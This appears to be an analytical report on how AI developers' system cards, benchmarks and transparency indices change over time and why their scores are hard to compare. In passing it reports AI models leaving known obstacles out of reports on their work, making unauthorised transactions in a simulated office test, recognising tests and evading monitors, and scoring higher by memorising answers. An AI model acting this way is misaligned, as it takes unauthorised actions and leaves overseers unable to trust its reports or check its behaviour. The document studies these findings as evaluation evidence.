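Readers can follow these measures across the five models. OpenAI had just merged its "harassment" test into "hate", but the table gives results on the merged test for the older models too, so the scores in that row are comparable. GPT-5.1's "hate" score in an earlier card comes from a different test. OpenAI also renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the test, so a database that matches tests by name would wrongly split one series into two.

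The gore scores fell enough for OpenAI to mention them as an exception to otherwise similar results. All the scores, including those of two smaller GPT-5.6 models, are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test has 65 prompts. If so, acceptable replies fell from 52 for GPT-5.5 to 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That drop is about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, so it could easily be chance. The drop from GPT-5.2, the best-scoring earlier model, is about 2.4 standard errors and harder to attribute to chance, although choosing the best model for comparison exaggerates the difference.

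OpenAI tested recent snapshots of the older models, so the GPT-5.1 column may show results for a version released months after the original. The comparison is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but not to someone who wants to know how safe GPT-5.1 was at launch.

Readers can't follow OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, for example, from one release to the next. Before a release, the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts how many of the new replies break its rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Both figures come from the same kind of simulation, so they can be compared. OpenAI had published similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, and by July it had real usage data to check them against. But it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair check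 infeasible, so readers couldn't see whether the forecasts had come true.

By the time of the GPT-6 Astra card in September, the main tests outside the dangerous-capability section had changed as follows:

| Test | Changes | Older models on the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harder prompts in place of the "Standard" set; Astra's measure covers actions as well as replies | Back to GPT-5.1 in the GPT-5.6 card |
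| Harmful requests with images | Same test since the launch of ChatGPT Agent | Back to GPT-5.1 in the GPT-5.6 card |
| HealthBench | A version for clinicians added; scores adjusted for length | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Prompt injection | Two saturated tests dropped; automated attacks since GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Asking before risky actions | Simulated office work in place of a test with scores near 1.00 | GPT-5.6 |
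| Evading restrictions, deceiving users | Mostly new tests | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The office-work test shows how a change of test can look like a decline in safety. On the September test, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, even with OpenAI's policy on when to ask. OpenAI reports 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, so Astra was safer on that test. In July, however, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on a different test of asking for confirmation before financial transactions, a failure rate of about 2%. Comparing that figure with Astra's 4.3% would wrongly suggest that the problem had doubled.

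A change in scoring can reverse a trend. On the original HealthBench, scores fell 1.5 points, from 58.4 for GPT-5.5 to 56.9 for Astra. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. After the adjustment, scores rise 1.8 points, from 56.5 to 58.3. OpenAI publishes both sets of figures, so readers can at least use one set throughout.

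OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests again less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card. It then added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, which gives readers a baseline for later comparisons. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a "Blocker Deception" test that was not in the September list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed similarly to Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

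### Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's cards have kept much the same broad structure. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 covered capabilities, safeguards, honesty, safety as an agent and alignment, and Mowshowitz lists sections on the same subjects in the November card for Fable 5.2. The individual tests have changed more. Anthropic has kept VCT, the virology test, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. But the Future of Life Institute's list of tests for Opus 4.7 does not include the private set of 33 questions on biological weapons from the Claude 4 report, so Anthropic had apparently dropped it by then. Anthropic also added harder tests of safeguards for Opus 4.6.

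Humanity's Last Exam is one of the easier measures to follow. With tools, Opus 4.6 scored 53.0%, Mythos Preview 64.7%, Fable 5.1 65.6% and Fable 5.2 74.2%. The two Fable scores come from the same table. The earlier scores come from separate runs, and Anthropic has changed how it detects models looking up the answers, so the gap of less than a point between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1 means little. But an improved check lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 0.1 points, so such changes are very unlikely to explain the rise of more than 20 points from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2.

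VCT is harder to follow because Anthropic updated its implementation between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without changing its name. Mythos 5.1 scored two points higher than Mythos 5 did originally, but one point lower than Mythos 5 did in a rerun. Only the comparison with the rerun uses the same implementation for both models.

Some of Anthropic's most relevant evidence depends on human participants and graders, which makes trends harder to interpret. In one exercise, teams used a model to work on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders estimated how long the results would take to reproduce without the model. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. The newer model may have saved people more time, but the estimate could also be higher because the teams attempted something more ambitious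 or the graders were more easily impressed. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Verdicts on alignment risk are also difficult to turn into a trend. Anthropic rated Fable 5 as posing very low risk in June, then raised the rating to low for Fable 5.1 in September and kept it there for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also reported very low risk for Sonnet 5, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", so the label stayed the same even though the company's estimate of the risk rose. Verdicts on dangerous capabilities are harder to compare because Anthropic also revised several of its thresholds during this period.

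Model cards can change after release, so readers should check that they have the latest version of each. On the day it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1 with scores on a semi-private set. It also corrected its description of the training data to include the public test questions as well as the public training questions. After publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the limit for one test from one million tokens to an unlimited budget, so anyone repeating the test from the first version would have used the wrong limit.

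### Cards that depend on earlier cards

OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on 7 August 2025 and an addendum for GPT-5.1 on 12 November. The GPT-5.2 update, published on 11 December, relies on both. Referring back to earlier documents is a sensible way to document a small upgrade, but it doesn't show whether the company reran a particular test or assumed the old result still held.

The GPT-6 family's documentation has become more complicated to follow. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. A reader interested in GPT-6 Luna has to combine an appendix to the Astra card, an October update for Sol and Luna, and a further addendum dated 29 October. Cards may also leave out some versions, as the GPT-5.4 Thinking card did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

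Anthropic writes a full card for each model but often bases its conclusions on its earlier assessment of a stronger model. The Opus 5 card says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had found to pose very low alignment risk. This argument is reasonable if the tests can show which model is more capable and the new model has no worrying tendencies that the stronger one lacks. But if Anthropic had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it would probably repeat the mistake for Opus 5.

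This practice also reflects the order in which Anthropic releases its models. Fable 5 came out in June and the less capable Opus 5 in July. A chart of every Anthropic release by date would show capability falling that summer, although the company's best model hadn't changed. Readers following the most advanced models need to leave out releases that were never meant to be the strongest. Those who want to know what a typical customer gets can follow one product line instead, such as Opus or Sonnet.

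### Why companies replace tests

Saturation is the most common reason OpenAI gives. Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions, so later models can hardly improve on that test. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where remaining differences between leading models mostly reflect flaws in the test. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra scored 95.6, 95.5 and 95.5 on one variant of HealthBench, but 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now recommends.

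A benchmark can also stop being useful while scores are well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. It said that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. If the tests rejected correct solutions for 10% of the tasks, a perfect programmer would score 90%, and a model that rose from 80% to 85% would have closed half of the remaining gap with a gain of only five points. Another model could gain the same five points by memorising some answers, and the scores would not show the difference.

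Companies also add tests when they discover a new way for models to misbehave. OpenAI designed its test with planted vulnerable services after an incident involving Hugging Face, in which difficult hacking tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark were central. Models released before such a test existed have no launch-day score on it, but the company can still run it on any older model it has kept.

These are good reasons to add tests, but weaker reasons to stop running the old ones, especially safety tests. Once models reach the top score, a capability test can't show further progress, but a safety test is still useful for catching declines. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 on the extremism prompts, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. The scores suggest only four failures in a set of 53 prompts, but nobody would have seen them if OpenAI had dropped the test after the three perfect scores.

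### Linking an old test to a new one

When a company does replace a test, readers can sometimes connect the two series through a model that took both. This is called linking. A simple version assumes that each model has one level of ability and each test one level of difficulty:

logit(score) = ability − difficulty

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose model A took only the old test, model C took only the new one and model B took both. The figures in brackets are estimates:

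| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | (30%) |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | (81%) | 55% |

Model B's logit is 0.85 on the old test and −0.41 on the new one. Its ability hasn't changed, so the new test must be harder by about 1.25 logits. Model C's logit on the new test is 0.20. Adding 1.25 gives C an expected logit of 1.45 on the old test, or a score of 81%. The same method gives A an expected score of 30% on the new test.

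Converting scores in logits keeps them below 100%, while adding a fixed number of points may not. B scored 30 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Adding 30 points to every new score would give C 85%, which isn't far off, but it would give a later model with 75% on the new test 105% on the old one. Logits stretch the scale near its ends, so an improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of failures, is larger in logits than one from 50% to 60%.

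The estimate of 81% is less precise than it looks. If each test had 100 tasks and the results were independent, its 95% interval would be about 68% to 90% from chance alone. Each further test linked to the chain would add more error.

The method also assumes that B's developer ran both tests on the same snapshot, with comparable tools and effort, and that B had not seen the answers to either test. Suppose B could solve 60% of the old tasks without memorised answers, but scored 70% because it had memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. The new test would then be only about 0.81 harder, and C's expected score without memorised answers would be 73%.

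Faulty tasks cause a different error. If 10% of the old tasks reject correct solutions, no model can score above 90% without cheating, but the formula would predict 97% for a model that scored 90% on the new test. A more complicated formula can include this ceiling if someone has checked how many tasks are faulty.

The biggest problem is probably that two tests rarely measure exactly the same ability. The Humanity's Last Exam results from the earlier comparison provide a check. Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% on the older exam with tools and 68% on HLE-Diamond without them. If those scores are used to link the two tests, Fable 5.1's 65.6% on the older exam predicts 66% on HLE-Diamond, and Astra's 57.2% predicts 58%. Fable 5.1 actually scored 60% and Astra 64%. The predictions were each off by about six points, in opposite directions, and put the two models in the wrong order. Some models may gain more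 from tools than others, and no single number for a test's difficulty can account for that.

Linking is even less reliable for safety tests that a company builds from its current model's failures. Suppose B scored only 40% on the new test because the company had chosen prompts on which B did badly. The formula would attribute B's low score to the test being harder for every model. It would then overstate C's score on the old scale, because the company had not chosen the prompts to target C's weaknesses.

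Using several models as links reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities and makes disagreements between the links visible. The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the idea to many models and benchmarks, and OpenAI includes its own version in the GPT-6.2 card. Companies could make linking much easier by running two or three older models on every new test, and by running the new model one last time on any test they are replacing. OpenAI often runs older models on new tests, but when it drops a test, the model released at that point usually has no score on it.

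### Are the documents getting better or worse?

People often judge the cards by their length. Commonly quoted figures are 319 pages for Claude Fable 5 (counted by Mowshowitz), 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 has 80 numbered pages, so the figure of 77 probably refers to the card OpenAI published for a limited preview. That card opened with the five most important findings, one fewer than the July card. The figure for Gemini 3 is hard to use because Google splits its reporting between a model card and a safety report, and the count depends on which documents it includes.

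The cards have not grown steadily longer either. Mowshowitz put the Opus 4.5 card at 150 pages, and the summary *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.7 card had 232 pages and the Fable 5 card had 319, but the Fable 5.1 card had just over 200. The drop may reflect less testing, less repetition or more use of Anthropic's separate risk reports.

A long document can also leave out important results. Mowshowitz praised the Opus 4.5 card for being more detailed than Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that both described tests without giving the results. Much of the Fable 5 card repeated material from the cards for the preceding models. A page listing the number of questions, number of runs and exact snapshot for every test would be more useful for comparison than another 50 pages of charts.

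The extra pages include much more on alignment and the monitoring of models' reasoning. These subjects take up about 17 pages of the GPT-5.6 card, plus three pages of related outside tests elsewhere, while in OpenAI's contents list for Astra they run from page 20 to page 71. Some of the Astra material is new evidence, such as the tests of whether models respect restrictions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also began showing results as curves across levels of reasoning effort, which gives readers much more information than a single score.

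Still, competition could make the cards worse. As models become more dangerous, an accurate report of high risk could lead to regulation, public protest or objections from staff. A company that fears losing its lead would therefore have more reason to understate the risk just as accurate reporting became most important. It would also have more technical secrets to protect, so more of its claims would rest on evidence that outsiders can't see. Faster releases would leave less time to test the final snapshot and check the results. And staff might delegate the writing to AI models that can produce a plausible card but can't yet detect its mistakes.

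Anthropic published five full cards between 28 May and 1 September 2026, for Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic, describing some verdicts in the Fable 5.2 card as "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without stating what result would have changed its mind about biological weapons.

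But the companies' reporting has also improved. The September cards give more detail about pass marks and human experts than the reports from spring 2025 did. OpenAI has also published unflattering results, reporting that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led it to adjust when they refuse. AI models can help by running more experiments and reading more transcripts than human staff could, and outside groups are increasingly interested in checking the documents.

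These admissions are only weak evidence against the argument, because they haven't yet stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. It released Astra after finding that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that it had reached High for AI self-improvement. If the argument is right, a company will stop being honest when an accurate card would force it to halt while its rivals continue. Critics could add to that pressure by attacking a company for a flawed card more than they attack a rival for publishing nothing.

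The evidence in the cards can also become weaker from one release to the next, even when the cards are honest. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. The same alignment score is therefore less reassuring for the newer model, even if OpenAI runs exactly the same test and reports every detail. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from such a model mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a model that recognises more tests might behave just as well outside them.

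## What do transparency indices measure, and do their scores form a trend?

A transparency index scores companies on how much they disclose, so it seems a quick way to tell whether their reporting is improving. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can build many products on.) The average company scored 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Stanford announced the latest scores under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025).

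Some companies did withdraw information. But most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

### How the Stanford-led index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and which policies apply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer.

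To meet one indicator, a company must disclose the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* names the crawler, GPTBot, and describes two ways to block it. Partial answers get no points. Another indicator covers telling users that their conversations train the model. The researchers found a relevant passage in xAI's privacy policy but gave no point because it "does not directly address the indicator", according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*.

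For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model. Seven agreed and had four weeks, or up to six on request. The researchers compiled reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Two researchers then scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

Each company could also object to its scores or disclose more. The average score rose by 9.7 points at this stage, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. A company's final score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

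### What caused the fall in 2025?

The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. AI21 Labs' 2024 score is its 2023 score plus a reported gain of 50 points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
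| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. Those scores would make the overall average 40.2, which may be why the paper's abstract rounds it to 40.)

The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by 6.1 points on average, while the overall average fell by 17.2. The other 11.1 points come from companies that left or joined. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and removing them lowers that year's average by 2.6 points. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by another 8.5 points.

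With only nine companies, one can have a large effect on the average. IBM's score rose by 31 points, while the other eight companies' scores fell by an average of 10.8. The median change among the nine was a fall of six points, which is probably the best single measure of how a typical company's score changed.

Even that figure comes from comparing results on two different tests. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, nine are unchanged, 36 are adapted from old ones and 55 are new. Some became stricter. A company used to get a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after the model's initial training. Others became easier, such as those that now require only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Scoring some of the 2024 reports against the new indicators could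 have linked the two editions, but the paper gives no such scores.

A change in who wrote the reports may also have lowered some scores. In 2025, reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much as those written by companies. One reason is that a company can use its report to disclose something for the first time. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing and other resources, only company-written reports earned any points. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. On six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or terms of use, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

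Among the nine companies, only Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven barely fell, from 56.0 to 54.1. This doesn't prove that the change of author caused the rest of the decline. For example, Mistral lost 37 points, but it had also replaced Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, with a closed flagship model.

### What did companies stop disclosing?

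Three companies stopped disclosing information they had previously reported. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training set, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens, as well as its computing, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta had reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips.

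System cards also lost information. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how it enforced its usage policies with human reviewers and automated systems, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for the later o3 model.

These cases show that some of the decline was real, but not how much. The nine unchanged indicators would allow a like-for-like comparison, but Wan and colleagues give examples from them without reporting an average.

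### Did transparency really improve in 2024?

The rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 is hard to interpret for a different reason. The indicators stayed the same, but the researchers searched for public information in 2023 and asked the companies to write reports in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes 14.2 points of the 2024 average to newly released information.

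The change of method affected companies very differently. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, although the researchers scored each company on the same model as before (Jurassic-2 and GPT-4). Transparency did improve, because the researchers published the companies' reports, and AI21 Labs also released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. But much of this information became public because the researchers asked for it, so the rise in scores isn't good evidence that companies had started to publish more on their own.

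No two editions have used both the same questions and the same method for every company, so the three averages don't form a trend. A company's rank is somewhat more reliable, because all companies face the same questions in a given year. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. IBM's gain is strong evidence of greater disclosure, since many of the questions had become harder, but it may partly reflect skill at answering them, because almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' examples.

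The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. The index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presented it as current in July 2026. Citations of Wan and colleagues (2026) refer to the same edition, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that year. The 2025 scores cover models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so they can't show whether model cards published in 2026 are better.

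### Which indicators matter most for comparing models?

Most of the 100 points have little to do with whether readers can compare test results. A company can earn them by disclosing its water use, its organisation chart or its largest government contracts. The following indicators are the most relevant:

| What the company discloses | Companies with the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
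| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating tests of safeguards | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| How it numbers and retires versions of the model | 7 |
| A change log | 13 |

The most useful finding here is that almost every company (12) publishes benchmark scores, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only IBM did this for risk tests.

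Train-test overlap is the share of a test's questions that also appear in the model's training data. Reporting it would help readers judge the effect of contamination. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had reported it for only 9 of 30 models, and for four of those they had done so by releasing the training data.

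Companies scored better on the indicators for versions, but these are easier to meet. Seven of the 13 companies explained how they handle versions, which helps readers work out which model a score belongs to. All 13 published a change log, but any change log earns the point. A list of new features could earn the same point as a log like OpenAI's for the Astra card, which records corrected test scores.

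### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how responsibly they behave, and disclosure is only part of that. Its Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

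Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. The indicators had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute converted the grades to a scale where an A is 4.0, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
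| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – |

The institute kept 35 of the indicators from its previous edition, so its grades are a better basis for a trend than the Stanford-led scores. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain.

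But small changes in grade may not mean much. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points if that grade starts at 2.3, as the published grades imply. If one of four experts grading a domain lowered a company from C to D, the company's domain score would fall by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough to cause such a change. The panel also gained a new member, and experts may weigh the same indicators differently from one edition to the next.

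xAI's fall from D to F may partly reflect less disclosure. It didn't answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators.

The institute warns that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice because companies control what they disclose. For example, one indicator covers controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. A company that ran such an experiment and kept it secret would look the same as one that never ran it. The institute also can't verify most of what companies publish and has to assume it is true.

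Disclosing a weakness can raise a company's score on one index and lower it on the other. For example, a company that reports that its safeguards failed a test may earn a point for disclosure in the Stanford-led index, but the institute's experts may lower its grade because the safeguards are weak.

Few of the institute's indicators concern the contents of a system card. Even in the information sharing domain, five of the ten indicators cover voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice or endorsing a statement on superintelligence. The most relevant indicator for comparing test results, in the risk assessment domain, covers how openly companies describe their elicitation methods.

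The grades can also be out of date by the time they appear. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, so it missed Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The ratings therefore cover a company's standing policy, not the results for a particular model. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when grading safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts choose the grades. Agreement between the two organisations about a framework is thus weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

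### Why did xAI score both 14 and 80?

In December 2025, the Stanford-led index gave xAI 14 out of 100, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave it about 80%. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models, at a total cost of less than $3. Its "compliance" scores measure how closely the documentation matches the study's own framework, not whether a company complied with a law. The framework draws on the EU AI Act and the Stanford-led index.

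The two studies counted different things:

| | Stanford-led index | AI Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model | Grok 3 | Not listed for the scores |
| Scored items | 100, with equal weight | 36 in the table of weights (the text gives 23), with unequal weight |
| Points for risks, safety tests and safeguards built into the model | 10 | 49 |
| Points for data, computing and other resources | 34 | 20 |
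| Incomplete answers | No point | A middle category, "mentioned" |
| Scoring | Two researchers, then a reply from the company | Majority vote of three language models |

In the Stanford-led index, xAI earned one point for data, computing and other resources, five for the model and its release, and eight for use and policies. It earned none of the ten points for risks and safeguards built into the model. In the other study, risks and safeguards make up almost half the total score, so a company that published a detailed safety card could do well while keeping its training methods secret.

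xAI may also have published more by then. Mamirov and colleagues separately reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, a later model than Grok 3, and found that it concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. If they also scored Grok 4.1 or similar models, part of the gap reflects better documents and not a more generous method.

However, their scoring is more generous in some ways. A model can earn eight points for the name of its developer, its version, its release date, some links and the types of input and output it handles. A vague statement about safety also earns more than no statement, while the Stanford-led index would give both zero.

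An experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests how reliable automated scoring is likely to be. They had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. But it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expert knowledge to tell the difference.

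The researchers added the agent's useful findings to the reports before scoring them, so a careless search is unlikely to explain xAI's low score. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking their language models' scores against those of human scorers, so the models may have given credit for material that an expert would have rejected.

The choice of weights also affects which gaps look most serious. Mamirov and colleagues report that the 50 models lost 148 points in total for missing information on deception, more than for any other item. Deception is worth four points per model, so they could have lost at most 200. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, is worth only two points per model, so it would have looked like a smaller problem even if all 50 models had left it out and lost 100 points.

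A reader can learn little from either xAI score about whether the company tests its models for dangerous behaviour, though neither score is simply wrong. The Future of Life Institute's F grade doesn't settle the disagreement between them, because it is based on later evidence and assesses practice as well as disclosure.

### Can an index measure comparability?

An index scores each company separately, but two companies can be compared only on what both have disclosed. IBM scored 95 in the Stanford-led index and OpenAI scored 35, so at most 35 of IBM's 95 disclosures have a counterpart from OpenAI.

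Wan and colleagues come close to measuring this by calculating how often two companies got the same result on an indicator. Their measure also counts indicators where neither company disclosed the information, so two companies can match on many indicators while disclosing little. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85 of 100 indicators. OpenAI earned 35 points, all but two of which Anthropic also earned, so both companies disclosed the information on 33 indicators and neither did on 52. xAI and Midjourney matched on 88 indicators, and neither earned the point on 80 of those.

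Even when two companies earn the same point, readers may not be able to compare what they disclosed. IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose how much their models cost to build. IBM reported $10 million in total, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the main training run and the rest for experiments and later training. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million in total, with about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Writer's figures don't show whether it spent nothing on data or included data in another category, so readers can compare the totals but not the breakdowns.

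It can also be unclear which model a disclosure covers. The index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but the risk results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0 8B Instruct. A reader would need to find out whether those results apply to the newer model.

Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across the model cards they examined, including 100 from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. This variety makes it much harder for software to collect the same information from hundreds of cards.

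The reports that companies write for the Stanford-led index are more useful for comparison than the scores. Every company answers the same 100 questions, so a reader can compare two companies' answers directly, which is rarely possible with system cards. Wan and colleagues found that the answers became more uniform in 2025, after they began giving companies examples. But according to Stanford CRFM, only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

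## Do laws and codes require a common format?

Laws and codes don't require a common format for test results. The EU and three US states now require large AI developers to document their models. Some of this information goes into standard fields, but most of those fields are for basic facts, such as the release date. Developers still describe their tests and risk verdicts in their own words, using thresholds they wrote themselves.

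The table compares the main instruments. The EU's AI Act is binding, while its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are state laws on frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. The Hiroshima Process is a G7 initiative, and the OECD runs its voluntary questionnaire.

| Instrument | Fixed fields | Common definitions | Prescribed tests | Comparison with earlier models | Publication | Outside audit |
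|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lists of topics | Systemic risk | None named | None | Training-data summary only | None |
| Code: Model Documentation Form | Yes, with some free text | Size ranges, types of input and output | None | None | Encouraged | None |
| Code: Safety and Security Model Report | Required topics, free text | Four risks; companies set their own tiers | None named | Description of differences; scores only for an exemption | Summary, where necessary | Outside testing, with exceptions |
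| California, SB 53 | Seven basic facts | Catastrophic risk; companies set their own thresholds | None | None | Yes, with redactions | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same seven | The same | None | None | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same seven; machine-readable risk summaries | The same | None | None | Yes, with redactions | Every year from 2028 |
| G7 Hiroshima questionnaire | Set questions, free-text answers | Few | None | None | Yes | None |

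### The EU's form and its report

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then also test the model and reduce the risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

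*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) requires companies that sign it to record all the information listed in its Model Documentation Form, but they may choose whether to use the form itself. The Future of Life Institute's overview states that documentation must follow the form, which is stricter than what the Code requires.

The form is the closest thing to a common format in any of these instruments. It has date fields and tick boxes for the types of input and output. Companies describe the model's architecture and design in free text, with recommended lengths of 20 and 100 words. They give the exact number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) only to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. National authorities and customers who build on the model get one of eight ranges. The top range is "more than 1 trillion", which would include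 both a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 9 trillion.

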